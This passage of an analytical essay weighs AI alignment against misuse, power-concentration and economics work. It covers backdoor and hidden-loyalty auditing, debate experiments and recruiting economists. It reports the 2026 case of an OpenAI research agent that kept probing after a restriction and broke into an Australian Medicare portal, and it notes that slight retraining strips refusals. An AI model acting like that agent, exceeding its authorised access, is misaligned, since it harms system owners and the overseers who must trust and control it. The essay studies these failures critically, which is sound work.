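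Early work can easily address the wrong problems, though. Leaders in 1925 couldn't have foreseen many of the problems that a century of progress would bring, even if they had known it would arrive within ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favor measures that would help with many problems at once, such as better forecasting and advice for decision-makers. Their reply shows that some of the other risks need attention before alignment is finished, but a newcomer still might not find anything useful to do about them.

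### Does better alignment help bad users?

Progress on alignment could also increase the risk of misuse. An AI that does exactly what its user wants is less likely to take over, but more useful to a user who wants to kill people.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this tradeoff for AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. Such a system might disempower humanity if it has the wrong goals, but if it faithfully serves a small group, that group might use it to disempower everyone else. A badly misaligned AI wouldn't be much use to people trying to set up a dictatorship, because their plan has many steps and they need a system that reliably carries out all of them.

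An advance in alignment doesn't necessarily make misuse more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that this depends on whose goals the AI shares. If it gives weight to the interests of everyone who could be harmed, it won't disregard anyone's interests to serve its user. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to take over but not enough to be a dependable tool for a criminal. It could also be aligned enough to help a criminal but not enough to prevent a takeover, since a criminal may need its help only once.

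It also matters whether an AI keeps the same goals or updates them as people change their minds. Developers can't easily enlist an AI in a plot they think of later if it shares only the goals they had when they trained it, whereas one that keeps adopting their latest goals would join. But an AI with fixed goals becomes misaligned as soon as people want something else, which brings back the risk of takeover.

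Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then look at what alignment researchers actually do. The table summarizes their conclusions.

| Approach | How it works | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | People or another AI rate a model's answers, and training favors the better ones | Raises the risk |
| Representation engineering | Researchers change a model's behavior by altering its internal activity | Raises the risk |
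| Corrigibility | The system lets people correct its goals | Raises the risk |
| Robustness | The system behaves consistently when inputs are unusual or hostile | No direct increase |
| Governance | Governments slow down races, require outside risk assessments and clarify liability | Usually lowers the risk |

Companies commonly train models on feedback to make them helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more likely to give a terrorist accurate instructions, while harmlessness training teaches it to refuse. But a tiny amount of further training can remove the refusals, so someone able to retrain the model can keep its helpfulness and honesty without the protection.

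The danger therefore depends on how much access someone has to the model. Anyone who can chat with a model can try to trick it, but retraining it requires a company's permission or a copy of the weights, and representation engineering requires access to its internal activity. The model's designers already have all of this access, so they can use the same techniques to give a safe model new goals, and a government could force them to do so.

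Robustness research is safer in this respect because it makes a system's existing behavior more stable instead of changing its goals. If it worked perfectly, users couldn't trick a model into misbehaving. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think a highly capable AI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed. But if the designers had chosen the AI's goals badly, they might be unable to correct those goals, which could raise the risk of takeover.

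Their conclusions are speculative, as they acknowledge, and they examined only a few techniques. One extra researcher also probably has a smaller effect than a whole technique. Companies can't sell a model that ignores its users, so they would pay for most work on obedience even if nobody worried about takeover. A newcomer to that work therefore adds little to either risk or safety. Somebody who studies how to detect deception may do more to prevent takeover while giving malicious users less help.

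Still, an alignment researcher can't judge a technique only by its effect on the chance of takeover. Suppose a technique lowers that chance from 10% to 5% but raises the chance of an equally bad misuse catastrophe from 2% to 4%. The total falls from 12% to 9%, so the technique is worth using. If it instead raised the chance of a misuse catastrophe to 8%, the total would rise to 13%, and using it would be a mistake even though it reduced the chance of takeover by just as much.

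### Is any safety research safe in itself?

Critch (2024) argues more broadly, in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, that no technical advance in AI, including in alignment, is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. A method that helps a hospital's AI follow instructions would also help a secret police force's AI follow instructions. Critch thinks many researchers want a field that is certain to help humanity, so that they don't have to worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics, but he thinks no such field exists.

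Critch also says that advances in safety and alignment almost always speed up AI development. When researchers find a better way to make AI do what people want, companies use it almost immediately to release products and build tools for their own developers. He doesn't think this is always bad. He was happy with how quickly OpenAI released GPT-4, because the release helped the public come to grips with AI. He also mentions the argument that waiting could be dangerous if computing power piled up in the meantime and a later AI could suddenly use all of it.

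One commenter replied that making AI more obedient can be worthwhile even if we don't know how people will use it. This work helps on average if we are much more likely to die because nobody could specify an AI's goals properly than because an AI obeyed the wrong people. If an obedient AI later destroyed the world on someone's orders, the commenter would still say that alignment had succeeded.

The commenter is right that research can be a good bet without being certain to help. But making that bet requires estimating how likely it is that the wrong people will control the AI, and this estimate is a crude social model of the kind Critch asks for. A specialist can reasonably leave the details to political scientists, but he still has to consider the question, because a different answer could change which research is worth doing.

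In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger gives an example of how society can turn partial success at alignment into danger. Companies have no reason to deploy a system that is too misaligned to be useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes valuable before it becomes trustworthy, and companies have a huge incentive to use it. Krueger imagines making a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, the expected cost is $80 billion, or 80 times what he would earn, and nearly all of it falls on other people.

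Better alignment could get us past this stage. Until then, a liability rule would have to make companies pay for the risk in advance, since nobody could sue after the worst had happened. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, Casper also treats technical alignment as only part of the job, because AI could cause catastrophes through intentional acts or complex effects on society as well as through accidents.

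### Which technical tools protect against both AI and people?

Some technical work could prevent both AI takeover and human power grabs. Auditors looking for a secret loyalty can test a model in many situations, examine its internal activity and search its training data. The same methods could uncover hidden aims that nobody intended.

Testing a model's behavior wouldn't be enough to find a hidden loyalty. Suppose a plotter trains a model to obey him whenever he enters a password of 12 random letters and digits. There are about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ possible passwords, so an auditor trying a million per second would need about 150,000 years to try them all. The auditor has to find the loyalty in the training data or inside the model instead. The plotter may also falsify the training records or hire a friendly auditor. An audit for planted loyalties therefore needs to be more independent of the company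 than an audit for accidental misalignment, which the company's leaders presumably want to find.

Published rules for how a model should behave, often called a model spec, can also help with both alignment and other risks. Suppose an AI has to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that might be unconstitutional. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what the AI should do and how sure it must be before it refuses. Some people in AI safety consider such questions less urgent than learning how to align AI with anything at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a good rule is useless if the AI won't follow it, but they want answers for rare, high-stakes cases before they arise. If outsiders could verify that a model followed its published rules, other countries would also have a better idea of how threatening it was.

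Preventing an AI takeover and preventing a human power grab can require opposite rules. If an AI always accepts correction from its developer, mistakes in its goals are less dangerous, but it would also help a developer who wants to seize power. If it refuses improper orders, it can stop him, but it might also refuse a legitimate correction. A specialist who considered only takeover would be tempted to make the AI too obedient when deciding which orders it may refuse. This is the clearest case in which separating the problems could lead to a worse design.

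Security against tampering involves less conflict. It includes protecting a model's weights from theft, which is hard. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that even the NSA, Google and Microsoft have suffered severe breaches. It also includes preventing anyone from planting a backdoor, a hidden way to control a model, during training. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that insiders or foreign enemies could use a backdoor to take over an automated army. The same defenses would hinder a misaligned AI that tried to copy its own weights or alter its successor.

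At least the auditing part of this work needs technical researchers. Lawyers can write many of the rules and security engineers can protect the weights, but no older field knows how to uncover hidden things that a neural network has learned.

The w/E rule suggests that tools with more than one use are an especially good choice for a specialist. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment, 50 work on power concentration, and the two risks have equal weight. Work that helps only with alignment is worth 1/1,000. If a tenth of its value carries over to power concentration, it is worth 1/1,000 + 0.1/50, or three times as much. An audit may do less to prevent takeover than the best research aimed only at takeover, but it could let a specialist do a lot about a second risk without changing profession.

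### Who could have prevented the Medicare breach?

The June 2026 breach of an Australian government website shows how the work of several fields can fit together. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards typical of public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that an agency called Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

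The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data, read some of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or personal information. Nobody had asked the agent to break in, so this wasn't misuse in the usual sense. It was also far from a takeover, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct consequences minor.

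The news took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI's security team had reviewed billions of past agent runs and documented the breach by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened. The company then waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia on September 10. The message took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials.

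Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating and give a full account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI had also sent its warning to an address for security tips from the public, which Services Australia's staff checked once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22, according to Guardian reports summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

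The table separates what each field could have prevented without help from the others.

| Field | What it could have prevented alone | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The break-in, by training the agent to stop at a restriction | Delays in reporting any breach that still occurred |
| Security | The break-in, by cutting off the live internet or fixing the portal | Delays after OpenAI found the breach |
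| Law | Most of the 29-day wait, with a firm reporting deadline | The time before OpenAI noticed |
| Public administration | Most of the last nine days, with a staffed emergency contact | Anything before the email |

Two of the three technical failures were OpenAI's. Its agent kept looking for a way in after it hit a restriction, and the company had let it use the live internet without monitoring that would have alerted someone in time. The third was an ordinary software flaw in the government's portal. Fixing any one of these would have prevented this break-in, but repairing the portal might only have sent the agent to another website. OpenAI's agents had also breached systems at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department.

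OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives agents stored copies of web pages instead. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and triggered an urgent review by staff. Security engineers could have introduced both measures without making the agent better aligned. But a company can't block live internet access for an agent that customers pay to book flights, so alignment matters more once agents are released.

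The law failed mainly because it set no clear deadline or penalty for reporting. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of documenting it, the government would have found out about 26 days sooner. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, Albanese didn't answer directly. The government now plans a regulator that could punish companies for failing to report incidents rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It has also accepted a recommendation to consider protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Such protection could encourage companies to report an incident before they know all the details.

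A reporting deadline can't make a company disclose a breach it hasn't noticed. Another proposal may therefore be more important. Under it, a developer would commit an offense if it "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent its model from causing harm and the model then causes harm. This would give companies a reason to monitor their agents, although a court would need technical experts to explain which steps were reasonable. If the standard were too vague, a company might spend its money on lawyers instead of monitoring.

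Both sides had organizational failures. OpenAI chose to wait and then used a public inbox, while Services Australia had no quick way to recognize that this email differed from other tips. Two years earlier, the national auditor, ANAO, had found that the agency's arrangements for managing cybersecurity incidents were only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The agency agreed to all ten recommendations ANAO had made to it. Faster handling in September wouldn't have prevented the breach, but if the agent had still been inside the system, nine days could have mattered a great deal.

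A perfectly aligned agent would have made all these other precautions unnecessary in this case. But over billions of runs, even a very well aligned agent could cause accidents. If one run in 100 million ended in a break-in, a billion runs would produce ten break-ins. Alignment researchers can work on lowering that rate without learning Australian law or running a government inbox, and OpenAI didn't need a better alignment technique to telephone the Australian government in August.

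## Who is best placed to do the missing work?

Very few economists study an economy in which AI does nearly all the work, and only a few dozen people study extreme concentration of power. Alignment researchers aren't necessarily the people who should fill these gaps, because an economist or a political scientist who switched topics might do the same work while giving up much less.

### The researcher and the economist

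Suppose that in a year an alignment researcher can produce 4 units of alignment work or 2 of economics, while an economist can produce 0.5 of alignment or 1.5 of economics. The researcher is better at both, but gives up 2 units of alignment work for each unit of economics, while the economist gives up only a third of a unit. The economist therefore has the comparative advantage in economics. If each stays in their own field, they produce 4 units of alignment work and 1.5 of economics. If the researcher produced the 1.5 units of economics instead, that would take nine months. The researcher's other three months and the economist's full year would then produce only 1.5 units of alignment work.

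So the economist should do the economics, as premise 4 suggests, provided she works on the right question. If she won't consider transformative AI, her relevant output is zero, however good her studies of today's labor market are. The researcher could then do some economics himself or try to change her mind. The table gives the result of each option, counting one full year of her work if she agrees.

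| What the researcher does | Alignment | Relevant economics |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment all year | 4 | 0 |
| Economics for a quarter of the year | 3 | 0.5 |
| Economics all year | 0 | 2 |
| Spends a quarter persuading her, and succeeds | 3 | 1.5 |
| Spends a quarter persuading her, and fails | 3 | 0 |

If he persuades her, he gives up 1 unit of alignment and gains 1.5 units of economics, three times what he would have produced himself in that quarter. So trying to persuade her is better than doing the economics himself if his chance of success is above one in three. If she would stay on the topic for five years, a chance of one in fifteen is enough. The gain is smaller if her previous work was valuable, since she has to give it up.

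Comparative advantage alone isn't enough reason for him to stay in alignment, though. He should stay only if an extra unit of economics is worth less than 2 units of alignment, and under the w/E rule its value could easily be higher because so few economists work on the topic. If a unit of economics is worth 5 units of alignment, he achieves 2.5 times as much by moving. He does better still if he persuades her first and then does economics for the other nine months, since together they produce 3 units instead of his 2. Premise 4 therefore supports specializing only if a researcher loses more by leaving the work he is good at than he gains by entering a less crowded field.

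The numbers are made up, and they favor the researcher. Most machine-learning researchers would need years of training to produce any useful economics. That makes recruiting economists look better, provided some are willing to listen.

### Who has changed fields?

The best-known moves have been by economists joining AI companies and safety organizations. Anton Korinek moved gradually. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Anton Korinek* lists him as the economics lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, alongside his professorship at the University of Virginia. In June 2025 he became one of ten economic thinkers advising Anthropic (Hendrick, 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*). In March 2026, Anthropic announced that he was taking leave from the university to lead its research on how transformative AI could change economic activity.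 He joined the Anthropic Institute, an internal think tank that began with about 30 people from three existing teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

This may have made Korinek more productive, but it didn't add an economist to the subject, because he was already studying it. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, a Washington Post article (Tiku, 2026), reports that Charles Jones has also joined Anthropic and that Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago has gone to Google. Jones, too, was already studying the subject, and had calculated how much to spend on existential risk. In terms of the example, these companies hired economists who were already producing 1.5 units, but recruiting people who now produce none would add more.

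Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, where he works on measuring how long a task AI can complete, analyzing benchmarks and modeling recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development (METR, *Tom Cunningham*). This work is useful for predicting when transformative AI might arrive, but it is closer to the existing concerns of AI safety than to the question of how people would live without wages.

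Cunningham also spends time on persuasion. His website lists six talks between mid-September and mid-December 2025, including ones at Yale, the University of Chicago and the Bank of England, and he later helped organize the July 2026 statement on AI's economic effects. If each talk took a week to prepare and deliver, the six took less than an eighth of a year. At the rates in the example, an alignment researcher who spent that long on talks would give up about half a unit of alignment work, and would gain three times as many units of economics if one listener changed topic for a year. Nobody seems to have counted how many listeners did.

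His colleague joelbkr, a former economist, wants many more economists to switch. He says METR is in triage, with some of the most basic questions unanswered, and thinks the field is so shallow that economists could quickly make important contributions. He suggests running randomized trials of AI on real technical work, surveying the same technical workers repeatedly about their productivity, and working out which data from AI companies would be most informative.

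But the questions he considers most important are how soon AI could greatly speed up AI research, whether superintelligence would soon follow and what governments should do about both. He thinks labor and the spread of AI are central only insofar as they affect how much AI companies will be able to produce. So an economist who answered his call might do excellent work and still leave labor displacement as neglected as before. Alignment researchers who recruit from other fields will naturally describe the problems they worry about most, so anyone who wants the other gaps filled has to ask for that work specifically.

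Joint papers by economists and AI safety researchers seem to be rarer than these moves. *Anton Korinek*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Philip Trammell, Ajay Agrawal and Erik Brynjolfsson among Korinek's co-authors. This is weak evidence, since the list is only a selection. The shortage of joint papers may not matter much, because an economist who accepts the premise of transformative AI can do a lot without a machine-learning researcher as co-author, as the NBER volume showed.

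### The call for social scientists

Alignment also has gaps that machine-learning researchers are poorly equipped to fill. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, considered AI that learns what people want by asking them. People have biases and often know too little to judge an answer, so an AI that learns from them may learn their mistakes. Machine-learning researchers can improve how the AI learns from the answers, but most have little training in studying the people who answer. Irving and Askell wanted help from people who knew how to design careful experiments on human reasoning.

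Their main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. If the question is where you should go on vacation, one AI might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. You can then choose sensibly even if you had never thought about the passport. Irving and Askell hoped that the most convincing argument in a debate would be a true one. But a judge with strong prejudices might prefer the AI that confirms them, so debate could improve good judges' decisions while making bad judges' decisions worse.

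Irving and Askell proposed to test this with people playing the AIs. Researchers could study debates on difficult subjects before any AI could hold them, and the experiments would require no machine-learning background. When Irving and Askell announced their paper on OpenAI's website, the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists.

The first experiments found problems quickly. As Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup*, a team at OpenAI ran debates in late 2019 on tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One person defended the right answer and another a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes, but in early trials debates were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest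 debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from weak parts of their case.

The team responded by making each round of the debate focus on a single claim. The dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous wording and insisted they had meant whatever was convenient. So the team added cross-examination, in which a debater can question several copies of his opponent who aren't allowed to confer. With human debaters, a teammate can stand in for a copy. A liar now has to settle the details of his story in advance or risk contradicting himself. This seemed to help, but a dishonest debater could still make an argument so long that his opponent couldn't find the flaw in it.

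A later experiment was more encouraging. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes hiring half of New York University's debate team to argue about a story the judge had not read. Judges were more accurate after hearing two opposing debaters than after hearing one adviser who might be misleading them, and they better estimated how likely they were to be right. The accuracy gain was only just statistically significant, and the experiment covered only one kind of question.

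These experiments support Irving and Askell's case because they revealed weaknesses in an alignment method that nobody could have found by improving the AI alone. But their call didn't create many jobs. A cognitive scientist who had looked for this kind of work later estimated that at most two suitable positions opened each year. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues including Irving, still describes the human judgments used in alignment as "strikingly under-examined". UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda that draws on the 2019 paper, asks whether people would rate AI more accurately if they had more time or talked to one another first. It also asks whether anyone can reproduce the benefit of cross-examination that the OpenAI team reported.

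Irving, now AISI's chief scientist, has since widened the invitation to other fields. In an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, he estimated that alignment had received a few thousand person-years of work, most of it on a handful of approaches. He thinks an economist, a physicist or a complexity theorist (who studies how hard problems are for computers) might see something everyone else has missed. He cites public-key cryptography as a precedent, since it rests on a few ideas about calculations that are easy to do and hard to undo. AISI's Alignment Project now funds work in many disciplines, though Irving accepts that these efforts might all fail.

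Companies are also recruiting alignment researchers from other fields. Tiku reports that in July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman announced he was joining OpenAI's safety division, minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics. Premise 4 assumes that alignment requires one set of skills, but a psychologist who studies human judgment may have a stronger comparative advantage in alignment than in work on unemployment.

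### What keeps the fields apart?

Even if recruiting specialists is cheap, there are few of them, partly because academics don't want to look credulous. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger says most academics until quite recently dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

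Some of this reluctance may be superficial. Cunningham has argued that AI has a more than 10% chance of surpassing people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, and that economists should respond with the urgency of a world war. joelbkr says he knows tenured professors in top-ten departments who privately agree. He hopes to start a "preference cascade", in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next.

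Suppose ten professors all take transformative AI seriously, but the boldest will say so only after one other person has, the second boldest only after two others have, and so on. Nobody says anything, and each may conclude that the others disagree. If a visiting speaker raises the subject, the boldest professor joins in, then the second, and eventually all ten. But if the boldest had needed to hear two people first, the visitor would have changed nothing. Persuasion could therefore be much more or much less effective than the earlier example suggests, and it would be hard to know which in advance.

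joelbkr thinks it is worth having colleagues consider you a crank, partly because he expects their view to become untenable soon. A tenured professor can afford that more easily than a student looking for a first job. The student also needs publications, and AI changes faster than journals and conferences can review papers about it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. A student who wrote a careful study of one model might publish it after everyone had moved on to another.

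Lawyers face similar problems. In *The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding*, a 2022 post, a doctoral student in law complained that grantmakers with technical backgrounds found legal projects hard to assess. A proposal to compare trade secret reforms that would require AI companies to be more transparent might baffle them, although legal researchers consider the subject a major battleground. One commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had already given more than $80 million for AI governance. The student conceded that a shortage of people might be the bigger problem, adding that lawyers worry about their reputations and that effective altruism had been getting bad publicity.

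AI safety researchers create barriers of their own. Krueger asked some who worked outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. According to Transformer, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Many post their work on the forum LessWrong instead, where they quickly get detailed comments. But an economist is unlikely to look there, and if he did, the site's posts on subjects such as transhumanism might confirm his suspicions.

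Teams in the field also tend to hire people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that you have to vet strangers but not friends. Hiring friends is reasonable for a small team in a hurry, but when most teams do it, outsiders have trouble getting in and the field loses the benefit of their knowledge. Specialists in natural language processing, for example, complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. The 17 experts McLean interviewed named "being too insular" among the field's biggest mistakes, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

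Opening up the field could also push existential risk aside. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a popular movement that tried to address everyone's complaints about AI would end up dropping it. Hiring a few economists is much less likely to have that effect than a mass campaign. Leicht also considers the field's credibility with experts one of its main strengths, which is a reason to bring in more experts.

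Irving proposes writing down problems clearly in the language of the discipline that could solve them. A labor economist knows how to begin if someone asks how a government should raise money when wages are only 1% of national income, but she can't do much with a request to prepare for transformative AI. Writing such questions probably takes an alignment researcher less effort than any other kind of persuasion, because once he has stated a problem well, any number of economists can work on it.

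### Can company economists stay independent?

AI companies can overcome many of these barriers with money, data and computing power. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, found that the top 1% of industry scientists who publish earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. The AI researchers they studied publish less and patent more after moving to industry. Economists have little to patent, but they may also publish less if their employers dislike the results.

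Some evidence suggests that this has happened at OpenAI. WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cites four unnamed people who say the company became more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Cunningham left in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality work. He reportedly wrote to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* says that the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reports to the head of global affairs, who is known for damage control. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, had also left partly because of limits on what he could publish.

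A company can mislead people without falsifying anything, by choosing which studies to publish. Suppose its economists complete 20 sound studies, and ten find that AI helps workers while ten find that it hurts them. If the company blocks half of the unfavorable ones, the public sees ten reassuring studies and five worrying ones. Every published result is correct, but AI looks twice as likely to help as to hurt. The economists may produce the same bias themselves. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that people hesitate to start projects they don't expect to get permission to publish.

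Brad Carson, who chairs a political group backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He didn't name the companies. He compared the situation to working for Exxon, which wouldn't let its staff write whatever they liked about climate change.

The companies say their research serves the public. Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, says it produces better data for the world even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Chatterji says publishing quickly helps governments act while they still can. The Institute also has information available only to builders of frontier AI and has promised to report candidly on what it learns, according to Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check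 that promise, because they don't know what the Institute has decided not to publish.

Inside information is also less useful for some questions than others. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time, told Tiku that chatbot conversations won't show whether an outsourced worker is about to lose his job to an AI agent. To find that out, somebody has to watch his employer redesign the work, which a university economist can do as well as Anthropic can. But an economist who wants to know how much AI is speeding up AI research has good reason to work where that research happens.

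The conflict of interest varies by subject too. Amodei already warns that AI will disrupt many office jobs, so a bleak forecast about employment wouldn't contradict Anthropic's public position. An employee would find it much harder to argue that the government should break up the leading AI companies or tax away most of their profits. The Institute has hired Matt Botvinick, a former Google DeepMind research director, to lead its work on AI and the rule of law, which could easily include what an AI company's own leaders might do with their power.

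The field is so small that each departure matters. If 30 economists work seriously on transformative AI, the three who recently joined Anthropic and Google were a tenth of them. Molly Kinder, who runs an organization that studies AI's effect on workers, expects the new hires to push for more open data. But she told Tiku that there isn't an endless supply of experts who understand the technology and have the public's trust.

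People who stay in universities aren't entirely independent either. Stephen Casper of Harvard says most of his former colleagues on one floor at MIT have some thought of working for Anthropic one day, and that this alone can narrow what they study and recommend. He has promised never to work for a big technology company, though he would accept money from one through a third party.

Looser arrangements avoid some of these problems. As an outside adviser, Korinek could comment on Anthropic's research while the university paid his salary. Professors on leave can return if a company blocks their work, but they may be reluctant to criticize an employer in which they own shares. A nonprofit such as METR has no AI products to sell, although its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies, according to Transformer. An economist who studies wages may lose little by working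 at an AI company if he can publish freely, but research on whether those companies have too much power needs people who don't work for them or hope to get a job there.
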